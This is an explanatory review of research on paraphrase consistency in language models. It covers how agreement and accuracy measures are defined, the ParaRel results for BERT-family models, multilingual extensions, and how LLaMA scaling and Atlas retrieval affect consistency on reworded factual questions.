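# Do larger and better-trained language models answer reworded factual questions the same way?

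## What counts as the same answer to a reworded question

A language model is paraphrase-consistent if it gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, whether or not that answer is right. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Scottish painter Anne Redpath, who died in Edinburgh. A model might complete a sentence about her death with Edinburgh after "passed away in" but with London after "life ended in". Ordinary benchmarks use one standard wording for each question, so their scores don't measure this kind of inconsistency.

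Whether larger and better-trained models less often change their answers when a question is reworded depends a good deal on how one counts the changes, because a model can improve on one measure and stay the same on another.

### How a model answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers trained BERT, an early language model, by hiding words in a large body of text and adjusting the network until it gave the missing words a high probability. It is natural to test what such a model has learned with a cloze query, a sentence with a gap, such as "Homeland originally aired on ___". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability for the gap, and the most probable token is its answer.

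A model may respond with a sensible word that doesn't answer the question, such as "tv" when the answer should be the name of a network. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) therefore restricted the model's choices to the correct answers in their data for each relation. For place of birth, the model could choose only from a list of places such as Paris, London and Tokyo. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier, and infer that agreement would be even lower without the restriction.

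Most later models predict the next token from the tokens before it. Researchers can still restrict them to a list of candidate answers. Hagström and colleagues complete the sentence with each candidate and take the one to which the model gives the highest likelihood. Researchers can also ask a plain question and let the model write freely, but then they need to decide whether "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh, Scotland" are the same answer. They often leave this to an LLM judge, a language model that compares an answer with the reference answer.

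"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, or to the amount of training text. Hagström and colleagues test LLaMA, a family of next-token models, at sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Elazar and colleagues also compare versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on one million to one billion tokens of text. The version trained on the least text also had far fewer parameters, so differences between it and the others can't be attributed to data alone. "Better-trained" also covers other changes, most importantly instruction tuning, which further trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good responses and can alter its answers without changing its size.

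### What a paraphrase is

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. According to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), no definition is universally accepted, and some require only a similar meaning, or even just a similar context.

*What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) defines the notion that matters here, the quasi-paraphrase, which needs only approximately the same meaning rather than the exact equivalence required in logic. If a school says that its buses "seat" 40 students, almost anyone would call "accommodate 40" a paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy also accept "cram in 40", even though it adds a judgement about comfort. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. For 24 of these, they applied the operation to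 ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the result was still a paraphrase. Replacing a word with a synonym passed 95% of the time, switching between active and passive 85%, and changing the tense 70%. Replacing a device with the person who operates it ("the plane took off", "the pilot took off") passed only 30% of the time.

Some of this looseness is harmless in a news story but would spoil a test of facts. One of the 25 operations, semantic implication, pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". A model could correctly give different answers about YouTube's owner after those two sentences. Elazar and colleagues use the term quasi-paraphrase for ParaRel, their collection of reworded cloze queries, but its rewordings mostly make smaller changes. In a sample of 100 pairs they found 41 synonym substitutions, 16 changes of function words and 10 changes of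 tense ("is developed by", "was developed by"), and semantic implication is not among the types they found. The useful test for factual questions is whether the right answer stays the same, which is narrower than sameness of meaning in general. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, come close to this test by asking human annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing".

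The question must also have only one right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one under the first wording and the other under the second has not contradicted itself. Elazar and colleagues exclude such relations from their measure of consistency, but this does not remove the problem entirely. Hagström and colleagues point out that the list of possible birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that switches between those two may be right both times, yet a string comparison counts the answers as different. Some measured inconsistency therefore comes from the scoring rather than from contradictory answers.

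### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Suppose a model completes four sentences about Redpath. Three use wordings from Hagström and colleagues, and the fourth is included to make the arithmetic more instructive.

- "Anne Redpath expired at ___": Edinburgh
- "Anne Redpath's life ended in ___": London
- "Anne Redpath passed away in ___": Edinburgh
- "Anne Redpath died in ___": Edinburgh

Let *n* be the number of wordings, here 4, and *c* the number that the model answers correctly, here 3. Four wordings form *n*(*n*−1)/2 = 6 pairs. Let *m* be the number of pairs in which the model gives both wordings the same answer, and *g* the number in which both answers receive the same grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The table compares the Redpath answers with those of two other imaginary models, one that answers London every time and one that answers London, Glasgow, London, Paris. The standard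 wording is "died in".

| Measure | Score for one question | Edinburgh, London, Edinburgh, Edinburgh | London four times | London, Glasgow, London, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | *m* ÷ (*n*(*n*−1)/2) | 3/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| All-wordings agreement | 1 if *m* = *n*(*n*−1)/2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Single-wording accuracy | 1 if the answer to the standard wording is correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
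| Average accuracy | *c* ÷ *n* | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Strict accuracy | 1 if *c* = *n*, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-wording accuracy | 1 if *c* ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label agreement, by pairs | *g* ÷ (*n*(*n*−1)/2) | 3/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Label agreement, all wordings | 1 if all *n* grades are the same, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model's score on a benchmark is the average of these values over all questions, which turns the ones and zeros into the shares that studies report. Elazar and colleagues and Hagström and colleagues average first within each relation and then across relations, so the relation between a musician and a record label, with 53 entries in the original data, counts as much as the one between a place and its continent, with 959. Studies also name the measures differently. Elazar and colleagues call pairwise agreement "Consistency" and strict accuracy "Consistent-Acc".

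The first model in the table answers three of the four wordings correctly, but only half of its pairs of answers agree, because its one wrong answer, London, appears in three of the six pairs. In general, if one of *n* answers is wrong and the rest are right, (*n*−1)(*n*−2)/2 pairs agree, which is a share of (*n*−2)/*n*, while average accuracy is (*n*−1)/*n*. With ten wordings, that means 80% agreement and 90% accuracy. The error lowers pairwise agreement by twice as much as it lowers average accuracy, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, and a ten-point gap between them may reflect only that error.

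Unlike the other measures, single-wording accuracy depends on which wording the benchmark happens to use. If the standard wording had been "life ended in", the same model with the same answers would have scored 0 on this question. Over thousands of questions, such luck can cancel out and leave an accurate average, but that average doesn't show which individual answers would stay the same if the question were reworded.

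For any set of answers, strict accuracy can be no higher than single-wording accuracy, which can be no higher than any-wording accuracy, provided the standard wording is among those tested. The gap between strict and any-wording accuracy also grows with the number of wordings. If a model answers each wording correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, its expected strict accuracy is 66% with four wordings but 39% with nine, even though the model is the same. Any-wording accuracy rises as wordings are added, since each one is another chance to answer correctly. Expected pairwise agreement stays about the same if the added wordings resemble the old ones. ParaRel has between 2 and 20 wordings per relation, so strict accuracy is a harder test for some of its relations than for others. For the same reason, comparing strict accuracy between studies with different numbers of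 wordings is not very informative.

### Agreement without accuracy

The model that always answers London has perfect agreement and zero accuracy. Real models can also agree on a wrong answer. Elazar and colleagues show that the larger version of BERT answered Microsoft to three wordings of a query about who created Yahoo! Messenger. They also report a trivial baseline that ignores the subject of the query and always gives the most common answer for the relation. Its pairwise agreement is 100% by construction, and its accuracy is 23.1%. A rise in agreement is therefore not evidence of knowledge unless accuracy at least holds steady. Hagström and colleagues add a stricter measure that counts a pair only when its two answers agree and are both correct. On this measure, the four Redpath answers still score 3 of 6, while the model that always answers London drops from 1 to 0.

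Label agreement has the opposite weakness, because it counts any two wrong answers as agreeing, even if they differ. In the table's last column, the model names three different cities, all graded "incorrect", so label agreement is perfect while pairwise agreement is 1 in 6. In a real case, BERT attributed Apple's iCloud to Microsoft, Google and Sony under three different wordings. If the grader always gives identical answers the same grade, label agreement is never lower than agreement on the answers themselves. The difference is greatest where models are often wrong, so a weak model can look very consistent by label on a hard benchmark simply because it almost never answers correctly.

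Faghih and colleagues grade factual answers this way. They report the share of questions for which a model's answers receive at least two different grades, and subtracting that share from 1 gives all-wordings label agreement. They also compute the chance that the answers to two randomly drawn wordings receive different grades. Their formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, which lowers the measured disagreement because a wording always agrees with itself. For the Redpath answers, the formula gives 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 37.5% disagreement, while the six distinct pairs give 50%. The difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows, but with four wordings it is large enough to mislead anyone who compares the two figures.

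Any-wording accuracy can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, reasoning that a model writing freely would hardly ever produce a correct answer by chance. That seems right for an arbitrary date or surname. It is less convincing for Redpath, since Edinburgh is a fair guess for the place of death of any Scottish painter. It fails when there are few possible answers. The continent relation in ParaRel has five options, so a model that guessed at random and independently under each of four wordings would be right at least once on 59% of the questions.

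### Wording and sampling noise

All these measures count a changed answer as an effect of the rewording, but random sampling can also change the answer. When a model writes freely, it gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it commonly picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore return different answers when sent twice.

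Sampling one answer per wording can make a model appear seriously sensitive to paraphrase when it isn't sensitive at all. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 70% and London 30% under every wording. Two randomly sampled answers will agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and four will all agree only about a quarter of the time.

One way to deal with sampling noise is deterministic decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Faghih and colleagues use it explicitly for this reason, and choosing the most likely candidate from a list has the same effect. The imaginary model would then answer Edinburgh every time. The other way is to keep the random draws, send each wording several times, and compare agreement between wordings with agreement between repeats of a single wording. Only the amount by which agreement is lower between wordings than between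 repeats counts as an effect of wording.

Deterministic decoding and repeated sampling can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a model gives Edinburgh a 51% probability and London 49% under one wording, and the reverse under another, deterministic decoding will produce a different answer for each wording. Repeated sampling would show almost no effect from the rewording, because two answers to the same wording already differ about half the time. Deterministic decoding shows whether rewording changes the model's first choice, but not how close the alternatives were. Faghih and colleagues similarly warn against comparing their any-wording accuracy directly with scores that count a success in any of several samples from one prompt, because a model may find the right answer through a new wording, a new draw, or both.

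## ParaRel and the masked language models of 2021

Researchers began measuring how consistently language models answer reworded factual queries with ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They used it to test BERT and other masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The larger versions gave consistent answers slightly more often than the smaller ones, but the differences between model families were at least as large.

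### From LAMA to ParaRel

ParaRel grew out of LAMA, a test from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts each from the public database Wikidata. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dani Alves, "plays with", Barcelona. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one pattern by hand, a fill-in-the-blank query with a slot for the subject, such as "[X] plays with ___". They knew that the choice of pattern affected the score, and for some relations they found both better and worse patterns, so they treated the score as a lower bound on what a model knows. They argued that a conventional database has the same limitation, because a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the database calls the relation "works-for".

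Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise this lower bound by searching for better wordings. They extracted phrases that link subjects and objects in Wikipedia, and translated patterns into German and back. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel, but "DirectX is created by ___" with the correct answer, Microsoft. Choosing the best single pattern for each relation raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%.

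The model gave incompatible answers to the two DirectX queries, although both asked the same question. Jiang and colleagues saw the second query as recovering a fact that the first had missed, while Elazar and colleagues set out to measure this kind of inconsistency. They started with LAMA's patterns, left out three poorly defined relations, and added the patterns from Jiang and colleagues that were correct paraphrases. They then took more patterns from Wikipedia sentences containing a known subject and object, and wrote others themselves. Two other experts corrected the collection and discarded any pattern they could not agree on. This left 328 patterns for 38 relations, an average of 8.63 per relation.

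To check the result, Elazar and colleagues sampled up to five new patterns per relation, filled in a subject and an object, and asked graduate students whether each sentence paraphrased LAMA's original. The students' answers matched the researchers' labels for 95.5% of the 156 supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of the 61 control pairs, which combined patterns from different relations. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because only one student judged each pair and could reconsider any answer that differed from the researchers' label, but the researchers later fixed many of the problems they found. Even if one pattern in twenty were still faulty, only about one pair in ten would be affected, far too few to explain the disagreement between the models' answers.

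Elazar and colleagues calculate agreement only for the 31 relations in which they consider each question to have one right answer. Petroni and colleagues had put only 25 of their 41 relations in this class, so relations aren't easy to classify this way. A musician, for instance, can record for several labels. For the other seven relations, Elazar and colleagues report the same statistic under the name "determinism", and it is 52.9% for BERT-large.

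Restricting the model to a list of candidate answers raises accuracy considerably. BERT-large gets 32.3% of the facts in LAMA right when it chooses from about 21,000 words, and 48.1% right when it chooses from the candidates in Elazar and colleagues' test, although the two sets of facts are not identical.

### Results for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, each in a smaller and a larger version. They also tested a version of BERT-large trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the tokens of a word together. The majority baseline always gives the most common object for the relation. All figures are percentages, averaged over relations.

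| Model | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
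| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 | 45.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 58.8 |

BERT-large gives the same answer to two wordings of a question 61.1% of the time. It gets 48.1% of the facts right in LAMA's wording, but only 29.5% in every wording. The share of pairs in which both answers are right can't exceed average accuracy over all wordings. So unless average accuracy is higher on the other wordings than on LAMA's, both answers are the same and wrong in at least 13% of pairs.

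The majority baseline's strict accuracy of 23.1% is higher than that of either RoBERTa model. RoBERTa scores lower because it rarely gives the correct answer under every wording, not because it has learned fewer facts. Its any-wording accuracy is more than twice the baseline's.

In all three families, the larger version has higher agreement, by 2.6 points for BERT, 4.2 for RoBERTa and 2.3 for ALBERT. Accuracy rises by almost the same amount as agreement in BERT and RoBERTa, but by 11.9 points in ALBERT, so the relation between the two gains varies by family. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, has higher agreement than RoBERTa-large or ALBERT-xxlarge. Over this range of sizes, choosing a different family could matter as much as choosing a larger model.

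Elazar and colleagues suspect that the training text explains BERT's lead. Wikipedia was BERT's main source, while RoBERTa and ALBERT were also trained on much other text, which may have contradicted Wikipedia's facts or caused the models to forget some of them. This explanation would fit a test whose facts come from Wikidata and whose wordings come partly from Wikipedia. But the model families also differ in other ways, and Elazar and colleagues didn't test the explanation by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

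Agreement varies widely between relations. BERT-large reaches 92% agreement on which country a city is the capital of, but only 44% on who owns something, and the standard deviation between relations is 23 points. A benchmark with more questions about capitals and fewer about owners would make the same model look more consistent. Agreement on a single relation also varies between models, ranging from 52% to 90% for the original language of a work. Agreement is strongly correlated with accuracy, with coefficients from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large.

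### Facts that a model gets right at least once

A model might change its answer because it is guessing, or because it stores the fact but can't retrieve it under every wording. Elazar and colleagues separate these cases by dividing the facts into those the model gets right under at least one wording and those it gets wrong under all of them. They find that BERT-large gets 65.7% of the facts right at least once, and they take its failure under every wording on the remaining third as evidence that it doesn't store those facts.

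BERT-large's answers agree across rewordings 65.2% of the time for facts it gets right at least once and 48.1% of the time for the others. The other models show the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 17 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude that models are more consistent when the knowledge is successfully extracted.

That is true of the averages, but facts that the model gets right under every wording raise the first group's average, because agreement on them is 100% by definition. They make up about 45% of the group (29.5 ÷ 65.7). For the whole group to average 65.2%, agreement on the rest must be only about 37%, which is lower than for facts the model never gets right. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over relations. But it suggests that BERT-large gets some facts right however they are worded, and gets others right under some wordings while answering quite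 erratically under the rest. It doesn't seem to become gradually steadier as soon as it has some access to a fact.

The second group's figure is low partly because a fact with both right and wrong answers always produces some disagreement. BERT-large named Renault as the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss under two wordings and gave the right answer under a third. If it had answered Renault all three times, its agreement would have been higher.

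### More training text

The comparison between families can't separate the effects of the amount and kind of training text. A better test is the series of RoBERTa models trained on one million to one billion tokens. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) originally made these models for *Learning Which Features Matter*, to see how much text a model needs before it generalises from grammar rather than from superficial features of a sentence.

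The table combines Elazar and colleagues' results, given as percentages, with details from the models' documentation, nyu-mll's *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about hidden tokens, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Each range covers the three published models of that kind, and Elazar and colleagues tested one of the three.

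| Training tokens | Parameters | Perplexity | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 134–153 | 11.2 | 37.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | 17.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | 22.1 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 18.0 |

Accuracy rises at every step, but the model trained on the least text answers reworded queries the same way more often than the models trained on ten and a hundred times as much. Its smaller size may play a part. Its perplexity also suggests that it has barely learned to predict text, so it may give the same few common words whatever the query, much as the majority baseline does. Elazar and colleagues did not test this, but the model's accuracy of 11.2% makes it unlikely that it is more consistent because it has learned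 the facts better.

None of the first three models reaches the accuracy of the majority baseline. They have learned so few of the facts that differences in agreement between them are weak evidence of how reliably a model retrieves what it has learned. Only the last step produces a model that has clearly learned some of the facts. In this one case, better training improved agreement more than accuracy, by 19.1 points compared with 15.9.

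The gains don't continue at that rate. Warstadt and colleagues put the training text of the standard RoBERTa-base at about 30 billion words, roughly thirty times as much as the last model in the series had. The standard model is only 1.0 point more accurate and has 1.5 points more agreement, and its strict accuracy is 1.6 points lower. The smaller models were trained on about three parts Wikipedia to one part books, in imitation of BERT's training text, whereas Wikipedia is a small part of the standard RoBERTa's training text. The comparison therefore fits the suspicion that the kind of text matters, but the amount of text differs too. Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that training bigger models on more data "is not always beneficial".

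### Changes of syntax alone

Most rewordings in ParaRel change both vocabulary and sentence structure. To isolate structure, Elazar and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses the grammatical links between words, to select pairs of patterns that use the same vocabulary but connect subject and object by different grammatical paths. For comparison, they selected pairs with the same vocabulary and path, which differ only in smaller ways such as tense or word order.

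BERT-large has 67.5% agreement when the syntax changes and 78.7% when it doesn't. Both figures are higher than its overall 61.1%, but the pairs come from different subsets of patterns, so the difference between any two figures can't be treated as the effect of vocabulary. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) adds that the underlying LAMA prompts were not written with syntax in mind, so differences between sentence structures can get mixed up with differences between relations. The figures do show that BERT-large changes about a fifth of its answers even when the wording hardly changes.

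Larger models do not consistently agree more when only the syntax changes. Agreement is 67.9% for BERT-base and 67.5% for BERT-large. It rises from 66.9% for the smaller RoBERTa to 69.7% for the larger, but falls from 62.3% for ALBERT-base to 51.7% for ALBERT-xxlarge. ALBERT-xxlarge is also less consistent than ALBERT-base when the syntax stays the same, so its small overall advantage in agreement must come from other kinds of rewording.

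### Internal representations

Before BERT chooses an answer, its last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, at the position of the gap. Elazar and colleagues plotted these vectors for capitals, and most of them clustered by sentence pattern. The vector for "The capital of Wales is ___" was usually closer to the vector for the same sentence about another country than to the one for a reworded sentence about Wales, such as "Wales's capital, ___". This suggests that the vectors didn't mainly represent facts about the subject.

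They checked this by using an algorithm to sort the vectors into clusters, first as many as there were patterns and then as many as there were subjects. The clusters matched the patterns better than the subjects, and the result was similar with objects in place of subjects.

The evidence suggests that this clustering doesn't cause the inconsistency. BERT-large is highly consistent on capitals even though its vectors for that relation cluster by pattern. Across relations, the strength of the clustering had almost no correlation with agreement, except in the whole-word-masking version of BERT, where the correlation was about 0.4. Elazar and colleagues infer that only part of the vector determines the answer, and that most of the distance between vectors reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer.

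Their more general explanation is that the training objective, predicting hidden words, does not require a model to give the same fact in different styles of text. If Wikipedia and Reddit contradict each other, a model can predict both well by recognising the style and answering accordingly. Elazar and colleagues also tried adding a term to the objective that penalises inconsistent answers.

### Limits of the test

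ParaRel only tests facts whose answer is a single token in every model's vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues had introduced a similar restriction because longer answers require choices about how to search for and score them, which would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. ParaRel's restriction left Elazar and colleagues with 26,813 facts. It favours names common enough to have their own token, such as Paris or Microsoft, and excludes many obscure places and companies. Agreement on the excluded facts could well be lower.

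Some of the wordings are also unnatural. Few people would write that someone "expired at" Edinburgh. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "born in" with Amsterdam but completed "native to" with Madagascar, perhaps because "native to" so often describes plants and animals. This is still an inconsistency, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary change of wording. Hagström and colleagues, who later cleaned the data, found unidiomatic combinations of pattern and answer, such as "Solar Mass is named after Sun", in 6 of the 30 relations they used, and overlapping answer options in 12.

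*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) gives some reason to worry less about this. It scores patterns from several datasets on four measures of quality. The scores add up to 3.67 for a sample of 200 ParaRel patterns and 3.71 for LAMA's 41 hand-written ones. ParaRel's patterns are therefore about as good on average as the LAMA patterns it started from, though a few relations could still have bad wordings. Awkward phrasing also seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because BERT-large often changed its answer even when the vocabulary and syntax stayed the same.

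The most obvious limit is the age of the models. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, while the largest LLaMA model that Hagström and colleagues test has almost 200 times as many. The task is also different, since masked models can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, as in "___ owns Border TV", whereas later models that predict the next token can only add words at the end. Faghih and colleagues apply strict and any-wording accuracy to models such as GPT-4o, which write their own answers to ordinary questions. The 2021 percentages shouldn't be used to predict how such models will score.

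### ParaRel in other languages

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended ParaRel to 45 languages besides English. They ran the patterns through five translation systems and kept a translation if at least two systems produced it or it came from Microsoft's system, which native speakers had found reliable in several languages. Fourteen native speakers then reviewed half the patterns in 11 languages. On average, they judged 16% wrong and amended another 20%. Correcting these changed the results very little, so poor translation is probably not the main reason for low agreement, at least in the reviewed languages.

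Fierro and Søgaard also allowed answers of several tokens, scoring each by the average probability of its tokens. They tested mBERT, a version of BERT for 104 languages, and XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa. Each averaged 43% pairwise agreement. In English, mBERT reached 53%, the same as the English-only BERT under the same conditions, so learning many languages did not make it less consistent in English. Most other languages scored lower, with Vietnamese a notable exception.

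mBERT gives the same answer to both wordings in 52% of Japanese pairs, almost as often as in English, but it answers only 15% of the Japanese queries correctly. It often repeats the same common but wrong word whatever the wording. It answers both wordings correctly in 10% of Japanese pairs, compared with 28% of English pairs.

The results also depend on punctuation. Removing the full stop at the end of each sentence lowered the English BERT's accuracy from 39% to 32% and its agreement from 57% to 53%. In simplified Chinese, the same change raised mBERT's agreement from 46% to 51%. Fierro and Søgaard removed all final punctuation when they compared languages because the translation systems had not added it consistently.

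XLM-R has a reported 560 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text, while mBERT has a reported 110 million and was trained on Wikipedia. XLM-R's agreement varied less across languages and was much higher than mBERT's in Greek, but on average XLM-R was no more consistent than mBERT and was less accurate. As with BERT and RoBERTa in English, the smaller model trained on Wikipedia did at least as well as a larger one trained on much more text.

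## LLaMA and Atlas on a cleaned ParaRel

The masked models of 2021 had at most a few hundred million parameters, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size. In 2023, Hagström and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on a corrected version of ParaRel, the largest model almost ten times the size of the smallest. They also tested Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves passages from Wikipedia before it answers. Pairwise agreement rose slowly with the size of the LLaMA model and was higher for Atlas than for any of them.

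### Removing duplicate and contradictory facts

ParaRel's measure of agreement relies on each question having one right answer, but Hagström and colleagues found entries that had more than one. The data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. A model that answered Sony under one wording and Nintendo under another would score lower on agreement, even though the data supported both answers. Its accuracy would also fall, because either answer is counted as wrong for one of the two entries. Other entries were exact repeats. "Audi R8", produced by Audi, occurred twice because Wikidata has separate records for a racing car and a sports car with that name.

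They removed every entry whose combination of subject and relation occurred more than once. This applied to 280 of the 900 entries in the relation between a place and its official language, so they dropped that whole relation. The other 30 relations lost 367 entries in total, and none lost more than 10% of its entries. The cleaned version has 21,830 facts across 30 relations, down from 23,097 across 31.

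The cleaning hardly changed the scores. On the cleaned version, BERT-large has 60% agreement, 48% accuracy and 29% strict accuracy, all within two points of what Elazar and colleagues reported. Contradictory entries were therefore not a major cause of the inconsistency found in 2021.

### Four sizes of LLaMA

The table gives the results for LLaMA as percentages, averaged over relations. The model sizes and amounts of training text come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models.

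| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy | Accuracy minus strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 67 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 70 | 68 | 39 | 31 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 75 | 70 | 42 | 33 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 75 | 71 | 43 | 32 |

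Hagström and colleagues estimate that agreement increases by about 1% per doubling in size. The largest model is 3.3 doublings above the smallest, so a gain of four points is 1.2 points per doubling. Since the published figures are rounded, the true value could be from 0.9 to 1.5. If this rate continued, a model would need to be well over a hundred times as large as LLaMA-65B to reach 80% agreement, though four models are too few to support much extrapolation.

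The step from 13 to 33 billion parameters also came with 40% more training text. Only the first and last steps in the table increase the model's size but keep the amount of text constant. Agreement rises by one point in both, which fits the estimate. Accuracy rises by three points in the first step and doesn't rise in the last.

Hagström and colleagues also conclude that larger size brings diminishing returns. This is true per added parameter, since a constant gain per doubling means that each further point takes twice as many added parameters as the one before. The figures don't show that the gain per doubling is shrinking. In the paper, the researchers call the effect of scaling "sizeable", but on a poster about the same results they write that larger models improve consistency "only marginally". The second description seems closer to the numbers for agreement.

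Strict accuracy rises by seven points from LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-65B, almost as much as accuracy, so the gap between them barely changes. LLaMA-65B gets 75% of the facts right in LAMA's wording but only 43% right in every wording. About 43% of the facts it would get right on an ordinary benchmark therefore come out wrong in at least one other wording, compared with 46% for LLaMA-7B. A nearly tenfold increase in size produced more correct answers but did not make them much more likely to stay correct when the question was reworded.

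Agreement improves mainly on facts that the model can answer. For facts it gets right under at least one wording, agreement rises from 69% for the smallest model to 73% for the largest. For facts it always gets wrong, agreement rises from 48% for the smallest model to 50% for the next size up, then stays there.

### How retrieval works

A retrieval-augmented model reads relevant text before it answers, so it doesn't have to rely only on what its parameters store. Atlas, which Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, introduced, has two parts, a retriever that finds passages and a reader that answers from them. It handles a query as follows:

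1. The retriever turns the query into a vector. It has already turned every passage in its collection into a vector in the same way.
2. It computes a similarity score between the query's vector and each passage's vector, and selects the passages with the highest scores.
3. The reader processes each of these passages separately, together with the query.
4. The reader combines what it has computed from all the passages and produces a single answer.

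Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas's retriever and language model together. Training pushed the retriever to give higher scores to passages that made the correct output more likely. One of the training tasks was to fill in hidden words, so Atlas can answer cloze queries without further training. For the cleaned ParaRel, Hagström and colleagues retrieved 20 passages per query from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which should match the age of the facts. They restricted the answers to the listed candidates.

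There are two reasons to expect retrieval to make answers more consistent. The retriever only has to match a query to existing text about the same fact, which is a narrower task than producing an answer, so small changes of wording should affect it less. And if two wordings retrieve the same passages, the reader model has the same evidence for both answers. Neither effect is guaranteed. The poster by Hagström and colleagues illustrates retrieval with passages about Anne Redpath that mention Galashiels, Hawick and the South of France, but not Edinburgh, where she died. A reader model given only these passages would have to rely on its stored knowledge for her place of death, or pick one of the wrong places.

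### Atlas with and without retrieval

Hagström and colleagues tested Atlas-base, which has 330 million parameters, with its normal retrieval and with no passages. They then replaced the retrieved passages to see whether it matters more that the evidence is the same for every wording or that it is relevant. In one experiment, they used the passages retrieved for one wording for all the others. In another, they used passages retrieved for a different subject of the same relation, and in a third, random passages.

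| Passages given to Atlas-base | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 60 | 24 |
| Retrieved separately for each wording | 80 | 74 | 42 |
| Same relevant passages for every wording | 80 | 79 | 48 |
| Same passages about another subject | 42 | 61 | 23 |
| Same random passages | 42 | 58 | 22 |

Normal retrieval raises Atlas's agreement by 14 points and almost doubles its accuracy. This comparison could exaggerate the benefit, because Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas to work with passages, and it may do unusually badly without them. But T5-base, from which Atlas was built, has 59% agreement and 39% accuracy, and BERT-large has 60% and 48%. All three models are roughly the same size and have about 60% agreement without retrieval. A proper control would be an Atlas trained on the same text without retrieval, but no such model was available.

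Atlas-base also has higher agreement than LLaMA-65B (74% compared with 71%) and higher accuracy (80% compared with 75%), although LLaMA-65B has almost 200 times as many parameters. Hagström and colleagues put the ratio at 90, which doesn't match the sizes they give. Atlas also needs a large collection of text, which the parameter count doesn't include. Izacard and colleagues used a Wikipedia index of 37 million passages. This collection suits the test well because the test's facts come from Wikidata, and many of them appear in Wikipedia. Only 4.5% of LLaMA's training text came from Wikipedia.

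Atlas-base does no better than LLaMA-65B on strict accuracy (42% compared with 43%). Retrieval raised Atlas-base's accuracy by 39 points but its strict accuracy by only 18, so the gap between the two measures grew from 17 points to 38. Atlas gains many facts from Wikipedia that it gets right in LAMA's wording but not in all the others. A few awkward wordings may cause many of the errors, since a single bad wording is enough to fail a question on strict accuracy but lowers agreement much less.

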